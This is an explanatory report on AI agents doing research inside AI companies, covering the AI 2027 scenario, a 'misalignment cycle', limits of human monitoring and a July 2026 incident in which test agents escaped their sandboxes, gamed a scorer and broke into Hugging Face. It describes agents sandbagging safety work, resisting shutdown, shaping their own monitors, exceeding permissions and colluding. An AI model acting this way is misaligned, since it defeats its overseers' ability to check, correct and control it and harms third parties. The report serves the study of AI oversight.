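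Finally, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the new model. People still made these decisions in November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but they may rely on agents' reports and recommendations. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A company's safety committee would probably be warier than the people in the trial, but it would have less time for each decision if new models came faster.

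None of this requires an agent to gain new access or anyone to break a rule. The agent doesn't have to be scheming either, since a bad habit could pass from one model to the next without any agent intending it.

Stix and colleagues also suggest how a deliberate version might develop. They imagine a company that gives an AI the broad mission of improving AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and more freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. Each time it quietly gets around one, it makes more progress, which in effect rewards the behaviour. Eventually it routinely seeks power and avoids oversight. The reward is the weak step in this scenario, because an agent's success at everyday work changes its weights only if the company later trains it on that work,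 or on tasks with similar obstacles. Companies have good reason to do this, since records of real research are valuable training data, but they could remove the episodes in which the agent got around a rule.

Automation would leave people less time to notice. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. They suppose that an AI researcher would cut it to a ninth each year, which is two years of progress in one, so a year of progress would take six months. (They describe this as tripling the rate of progress. If that meant three years of progress in one, the computing needed would fall to a twenty-seventh each year, and a year of progress would take four months.) The company would also want to replace each AI researcher as soon as it had a better one, and might start using the new model before it had finished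 checking the old one.

In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues called this process, when it repeats, a "misalignment cycle". Each generation of agents passes its misalignment on to the next, which is more capable and can therefore do more harm. Pistillo and colleagues think the cycle could begin without the kind of intelligence explosion Good described.

The cycle isn't inevitable, because each new generation gives people another chance to find the fault. If a fault had an 80% chance of passing undetected into each new model, it would have only about a 33% chance of surviving five generations. The cycle becomes much more likely if the chance of detection falls with each generation. Pistillo and colleagues give reasons to expect that: more capable models are better at hiding misalignment, agents produce more work than people can review, and companies hand more of the reviewing to other agents.

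### The story of OpenBrain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest story of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to develop the next. It splits into two endings in October 2027, a "race" and a "slowdown".

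OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 around the end of 2025 and lets it write code and browse the web. Its researchers use Agent-1 in their work, and in early 2026 they make as much progress on algorithms in a week as they would in a week and a half without it. In Bostrom's story, an AI on an isolated computer has to persuade someone to give it an internet connection or hack its way to one. Agent-1 doesn't need to do either, because it has had a connection since training.

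By January 2027 OpenBrain's researchers each manage a team of Agent-2 copies, and progress on algorithms is three times as fast as it would be without AI. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company decides not to release it but keeps using it internally. Agent-2 makes no attempt to leave, but Chinese spies steal its weights. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, all in less than two hours. As in the older stories, the human with access is a weak point, but here a spy exploits him and the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone.

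Agent-3 follows in March. By June OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies, which write, test and merge code on their own. The company uses 6% of its computing power to run them and 25% for experiments. Agent-3 gets its computing power from OpenBrain, whereas Bostrom's AI and Tegmark's Prometheus have to earn, steal or hack their way to it after they escape. Agent-3 also advises OpenBrain on strategy and how to divide its resources. It is misaligned but isn't plotting. It flatters people, covers up failures, and sometimes uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. People need several days to check one day of its work.

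In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. They handle the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily operation, and will design Agent-5. OpenBrain has written a document describing how its models should behave, but training has mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and has rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It deliberately does poor work on the few safety projects that might expose it, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

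The newer scenarios leave out escape, the central event of the older stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-4 doesn't try to leave its data centre. They ask, "why would it?" As long as it appears aligned, the company will keep giving it more responsibility and will let it design its own successor, and an escape attempt would put that at risk.

OpenBrain catches it anyway. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when "noise" disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Detectors trained to recognise thoughts about deception also go off. None of this is conclusive. The safety team's warning soon leaks to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

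In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and OpenBrain deploys it internally in November with access to the company's email and Slack messages. Agent-5 largely designs the system that monitors it and makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence. By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress and military leaders.

Agent-5 therefore has to influence people, but in *AI 2027* it does so through ordinary office politics and lobbying, not the overwhelming persuasion that Yudkowsky attributed to a transhuman AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe that it is safe. Nobody has to let it out either, because by the time OpenBrain releases it to the public in 2028, it already controls all the company's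 computing power and officials almost always accept its recommendations.

"AI 2027" keeps the covert phase of Bostrom's story almost unchanged, except that Agent-4 and Agent-5 go through it as trusted staff. It drops two of the six older assumptions, since there is no recognisable moment of escape and the AI gathers resources long before it leaves the company.

### Three paths to harm

A misaligned agent inside a company could cause serious harm in three different ways, which call for different safeguards.

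The AI could do harm within its permissions. Agent-4 does this when it sabotages safety research OpenBrain assigned it, and so does the agent that removes a filter from the training data. Passwords and sandboxes do little to prevent this, because the agent never exceeds its permissions. Somebody has to examine the work itself, or compare it with what the agent can do when it tries.

The AI could start a rogue deployment on the company's own computers. Stix and colleagues imagine a scheming AI that makes hidden copies of itself, takes control of data centres and runs secret research projects. This would free the AI from monitoring, but it would require doing something plainly forbidden. Hidden copies also need chips, which are expensive and in demand, so a careful inventory of what is running where should make a large rogue deployment hard to hide. But Pistillo and colleagues quote METR's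 finding from May 2026 that internal agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small ones.

Self-exfiltration is the third path. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that whoever holds the stolen copy can train away its safety measures. But the escaped model can no longer use the company's chips, read the company's code or shape its own successor, and if anyone notices the theft, the copies that stayed behind will come under suspicion. Leike argued in 2023 that an escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones. Agent-4 has even less reason to leave than the model he had in mind, because it will be building the next model itself.

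An agent might also move from one path to another. It could use its legitimate access to weaken the monitoring software, start a hidden copy, and then use that copy to work out how to get the weights out. A company that prevented sabotage within permissions would therefore also make the other two paths harder. Blocking those two paths wouldn't make sabotage within permissions harder, so even perfect security around the weights wouldn't have stopped Agent-4.

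### What the argument depends on

*AI 2027* makes many specific claims, which are unlikely to all come true together. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. Even at publication, their median estimates for such systems were somewhat later than 2027, which was their single most likely year. The dates matter less for the question of escape, because an AI that gained its employer's trust in 2035 would have the same reasons to stay.

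It matters more whether thousands of agents would share a lasting goal. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one has a habit of hiding failures, the others are likely to have it too, and that could be enough to pass the habit to the next model. A secret plan lasting months would be harder, because today's agents mostly work on separate tasks and keep their notes in text that people can read. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 several things that would make such a plan easier, including training in large teams, long-term memory, and the ability to think in long lists of numbers instead of words. They suppose that a single copy doesn't mind being shut down but that the collective does. They also admit that there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have.

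Another difficulty for Agent-4 is making Agent-5 loyal. OpenBrain had failed to give Agent-4 the goals it wanted, and an AI might fail in the same way. In the story, Agent-4 succeeds because it has 300,000 very fast researchers and gives Agent-5 one fairly simple goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. If alignment is much harder than the story assumes, a misaligned agent might prefer to slow down the work on its successor. The misalignment cycle is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires only that each new model be misaligned in some way, even if the models want different things.

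The scenario also requires the staff to miss the signs or fail to act on them. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice the problem, collect reasonable evidence and ask for a pause, but the committee overrules them because it fears losing to China. If one of the six who voted to continue had switched, the vote would have been tied. So the plot depends on competitive pressure at least as much as on Agent-4's ability to deceive, and a company with a comfortable lead might well have paused.

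Developers have large advantages over an AI that stays inside the company. They own the machines, can keep records of what every agent does, and can switch the agents off. An AI that had spread itself over hacked computers around the world would be much harder to study or stop. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". In the race ending, people could probably still shut down Agent-5 in December 2027, but they don't because by then they rely on it and see no reason to.

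In practice, people may be slow to use these advantages. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an automatic monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. They also imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people normally review about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, the review would take nearly two years. The example is a little unfair, since a company with 5,000 serious warnings could stop its agents first and read the transcripts later. But it might not do so if most of its research depended on the agents and most earlier warnings had been false alarms.

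Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies measure how much their reviewers miss by secretly planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Airport screening systems in the United States already test security staff this way by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. By November 2026 Apollo had tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but nobody had published such a test of the human reviewers.

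Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are much more sceptical of such scenarios. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they argue that an AI would have to prove itself reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and think defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the system.

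The argument about proving reliability works well against an AI that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, because such an AI would fail early, when its failures do little damage. It is less convincing against an AI that behaves well to gain trust, since that AI would also have a good record. The argument about examining the system is stronger, and Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree with it. In their scenario, detectors inside Agent-4's network help to expose it. Much then depends on whether such tools improve as fast as the models, and on whether managers will stop a valuable system on evidence short of proof.

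### Where the law begins

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British government's testers before deployment, but it has defined deployment as external only, so in May 2027 the testers still do not know about its newest models. Real laws can leave a similar gap. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to ordinary product law, which is based on the assumption that risks come from use outside the company and that duties begin when a product reaches the market. The European Union's AI Act largely follows this model, and Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, which may include service for its own use. But it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific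 research and development, as well as research and testing before a system is sold or put into service. A company could claim either exemption for its research agents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act is more explicit. Companies that sign it are expected to guard against sabotage and self-exfiltration by their own models, but they owe regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market.

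California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers internal use. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively" or provides for an independent check, and that the reports are confidential summaries without the underlying test results. The reporting schedule could also be too slow if AI research becomes much faster. OpenBrain goes from Agent-4 to Agent-5 in about two months, so it could build and replace a model between reports.

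## What agents may do inside AI companies in 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its research agent by June 2027. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, roughly an eighth as many, and people directed them much more closely than OpenBrain's staff direct theirs in the story. Outsiders know about such agents mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures, but these measure different things and may not apply to Google or Meta.

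### Counting agents

Pistillo and colleagues collected many of these disclosures, including the figure of 30,000, in November 2026. By then, Claude was also writing more than 90% of the code that went into Anthropic's shared code base. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and develop its own successor alone.

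OpenAI measures how long its agents run instead of counting them. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), until June 2026 the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the people there worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues give a ratio of 5.7 for November, which is about 46 hours of running time per human workday, or nearly as much as two agents running day and night.

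The two companies' use of agents is hard to compare. Converting Anthropic's 30,000 agents into a ratio like OpenAI's would require knowing how many people the agents work for and what counts as working. Anthropic has separately reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. If the 30,000 included waiting agents in that proportion, only about 6,000 would be active at a given moment. Anthropic's wording ("doing research and engineering work") suggests that it excluded waiting agents, but doesn't make this certain.

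Spending has also grown quickly. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. That figure measures the text agents produce, so an agent that tries ten bad fixes adds more to it than one that finds the right fix at once.

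### Automation levels

The share of code that Claude writes also gives little information about who decided what the code should do. Anthropic describes this using a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The shares in the table are for August 2026.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
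| AL1 and AL2 | Mostly people, with less help from AI than at AL3 | (included above) |
| AL3, "AI collaborates" | Agents do large parts under close direction, and people make the decisions and put the parts together | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "AI leads" | Agents do most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| AL5 | Agents, with full autonomy | None that Anthropic measured |

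(Anthropic gave the 26% directly and said that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The shares for AL3 and for the three lowest levels follow by subtraction.)

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new filter improves a model's training data. At AL3, she chooses which filters to compare, agents write the code and run the tests, and she assembles the results. At AL4, she asks whether the filter helps, and an agent chooses the comparisons, runs them and writes a report, which she corrects and approves. So a person still requested and approved the 26% of the work that Anthropic states Claude "leads". Even so, that share has grown sharply from under 1% in February.

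The 26% average can also hide large differences between lines of research. If it is spread evenly, people take part closely in every line, but if it is concentrated, agents may lead every task in some lines, from choosing experiments to analyzing the results. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such cases separately, since an agent could then influence a result at every stage.

OpenAI has published success rates for different kinds of tasks instead of automation levels. In September it announced an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, based on the previous six months. The figure excludes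 failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often an agent could finish such a task alone. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with unclear outcomes.

The two announcements are compatible, because an intern can still need help. But they describe something well short of the self-sufficient Agent-3 in *AI 2027*.

### What agents can reach

Agents at these companies write most of the research code. They also generate and filter training data, supply some of the scores in reinforcement learning, produce data and environments for testing other models, and summarise and analyse the results. They therefore already work in two of the places where a misalignment cycle could begin.

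OpenAI sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with especially clear increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An agent that takes over this job needs access to the logs and code of many internal systems.

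The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power by then. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power agents may use at their own discretion. This figure would be at least as informative as the number of agents. They cite an estimate that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world, but a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than is made today.

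The most systematic account of the controls around this access describes a hypothetical company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to construct a typical AI developer. Its agents can change code and infrastructure, and possibly the systems that train and test them. People normally review an agent's code before it joins the shared code base, and usually have to approve any command that is not on a list of permitted ones. At least some agents work in sandboxes. The weights have separate protections, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that several people must approve access. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that any real company does all of this.

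They then found about 50 gaps in the published descriptions. The documents describe sandboxes, access controls and monitoring in some detail, but not who writes the rules that these enforce. If engineers add commands to the permitted list one at a time, each for a good reason, a reviewer may approve every addition without anyone asking what an agent could do with the whole list. The documents also name someone who can widen a model's use inside the company before an audit is complete, but nobody who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may well exist, but an outsider cannot check.

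Charnock and colleagues list other things developers could usefully disclose, including how long agents usually run without human direction, how many employees have access to internal models, and what proportion of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews. The last would help most with the missing filter in the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers would help competitors, and suggest giving those to regulators or auditors in private.

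### What people still decide

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In its usage data, high-level planning made up a minimal part of what its agents wrote, which is consistent with this. At both companies, senior staff and safety committees make the largest decisions, such as whether to release a model.

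Agents have already begun to make smaller decisions. In one project at Anthropic, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. As agents take on more research, the company is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but as of November it had not said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest some candidates, including large training runs, the internal release of a new model and any change that weakens oversight of agents.

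A written list would be useful because companies have a strong reason to drop approvals one by one. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting for a person, removing all the waiting could let it do up to five times as much work. As the other steps get faster, human decisions account for a larger share of the delay. A rule adopted before that pressure grows is easier to keep than one introduced later.

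A list would not guarantee that the people on it think for themselves. AI companies have reported that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An executive who approves a training run based on an agent's summary could be in a similar position, with more at stake.

### Fifty transcripts a week

In the AI-box games, the gatekeeper could read every line the AI player wrote, but nobody could read everything 30,000 agents write. Pistillo and colleagues use figures from two Anthropic publications to estimate how much people at the company do read.

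After agents finish their work, an automatic monitor checks the transcripts, which record what they wrote and did. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts as possibly harmful, and people review about 50. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitor flags one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million a week.

At Anthropic, a person therefore reads one flagged transcript in 2,000, and one transcript in every one to two million overall. By Pistillo and colleagues' arithmetic, that overall share is 0.0001% or less, though in their summary they say only that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. For OpenAI, they infer from a company report in March that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of its coding agents' work went to a person.

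If a careful reader needs ten minutes per transcript, one person could read fifty in about a working day. At that rate, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 people working full time, which a very rich company could just about afford. Reading every transcript would take between 200,000 and 400,000 people.

The estimate is rough. If all 30,000 agents ran without a break and produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each transcript would cover only three to six minutes of work on average. That is possible if most tasks are small, but the two figures may count different things, and the monitoring figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

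The 50 are the ones that reach a dedicated safety review, but people may also see some of the rest. Engineers read some of what their own agents write, and other people may review the code. Most flags are presumably false alarms or minor faults. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before they reach a human reader. The imagined incident that produces 5,000 flags would add only a twentieth to an ordinary week's total, so whether anyone noticed it promptly would depend on those automatic steps.

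Anthropic acknowledges it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. A monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it checks, especially if both use similar models.

In the older stories, the human guard fails because an AI keeps talking to him until he gives in. At Anthropic, an agent's words are far more likely to reach another AI than a safety reviewer, and a reviewer who does see them reads a finished record rather than talking with the agent. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to be manipulated the way Steve is in Tegmark's story. The more ordinary danger is that the important transcript isn't among the 50.

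Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce what they call a machine-verified solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody has to read all that to trust the proof, but the machine's check would not reveal anything else an agent did during those 88 hours. Most AI research has no equivalent check even on its results.

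### How much faster research has become

If agents do so much of the work, a company's models should be improving faster. METR studied this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to interviews, training data and the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

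Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate included three models that Anthropic had finished training since July but not released, so someone who looked only at released models could easily have missed the change. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which did not include the newest models.

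METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, with the old rate of progress set at 1 and the new rate at 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate would have been 1.2 without it. That would mean AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

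Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. The argument is reasonable, though it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR also had doubts unrelated to the missing evidence. The index measures easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

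Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and citing its own research on how badly people judge such effects (METR, 2026).

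Even accurate answers would not convert directly into faster progress. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to try. If agents made the coding instant, the researchers could at most double their output. This example comes from a reader discussing a model by Thomas Kwa, whose assumptions other people at METR dispute. In practice the other work isn't fixed. A researcher who can get code instantly might try ten ideas at once instead of carefully choosing the best one, which helps, but probably less than trying ten well-chosen ideas would.

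Estimates differ widely on how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take gains about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5-fold, if the gain means everyone works that many times faster. A reported 12-fold gain alongside a doubling of progress falls between the two, but both of those figures are uncertain, so their ratio is weak evidence for either estimate.

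The doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached the threshold. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out a doubling.

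In November these assessments began to look too cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also judged the public version of the August report to understate the acceleration. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not claim to have observed it in current ones. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators*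 (Zinner, 2026) argues that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

There is still room to disagree about October. Based on METR's findings and the policy's text, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed. But the policy refers to progress attributable to AI, and on the reading above, a twofold total acceleration with an AI share of 80% is slightly less than a doubling. The uncertainty in METR's figures is much larger than that gap. McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

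At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a new limit on what the company's agents may do. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety research. This is a real difficulty, because a tool that makes experiments run faster helps both kinds of research. The wait does give people some time to see how a new model behaves before it works on its successor. At the usual rate, they would read about a hundred transcripts in those two weeks, although Anthropic could presumably assign more reviewers to a new model.

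## The July 2026 breach from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes with no direct internet connection got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, all of whom OpenAI had invited to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did and why.

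### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a file missing from its own task. Agents that came across such notes added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet.

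OpenAI's training runs were so large that some tasks were accidentally broken and couldn't be completed as intended. Agents sometimes earned a reward for getting around the fault. OpenAI later searched the records of a run that had contributed to the main model in the incident, and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply. In the scenario that Stix and colleagues described in 2025, an AI learns to get around obstacles because it is rewarded for doing so. Something similar seems to have happened here, though in training rather than in everyday work.

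OpenAI staff saw several of the signs. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to the test and the message board but advised that there was no need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI found the break-in and rebuilt the service by 6 July, which also erased the message board. It resumed its tests on 7 July. The managers who handled the outage didn't know about the board or how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The June alert is the most troubling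 of these because the monitoring worked and people still let the test continue.

### Impossible tasks

The test was called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives software with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough control over the software. There were 198 tasks (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board.

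OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. To measure the most its models could do, it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests either. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

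Each agent was supposed to work alone, but on 8 July agents found new ways to leave messages in the rebuilt service. Late that evening, one agent posted a request for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But some had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it and an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

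According to Wijk and colleagues, this was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had described the agents as trying to steal solutions to the test in its first statement on the breach, on 21 July.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check the labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since an old record could help with either. But an agent that already had its flag had little use for the solution, which makes the newer explanation more convincing.

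### How the agents cooperated

One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the main board, and began to organise the others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents claimed jobs, asked each other to hold off, and vetoed plans they disliked. Many agents followed these conventions sensibly, but the system sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

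Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise, because it had already spoiled its own chances and the result could save hundreds of others. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings, which may explain this behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July agents got one of the company's servers to return data that should have been private. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of its clusters.

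In total, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and took a limited amount of internal data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases and workplace chat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. A few refused. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. The agents on the board are not a fair sample of the tens of thousands in the tests, because most of them had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

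At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

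On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in on its systems, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

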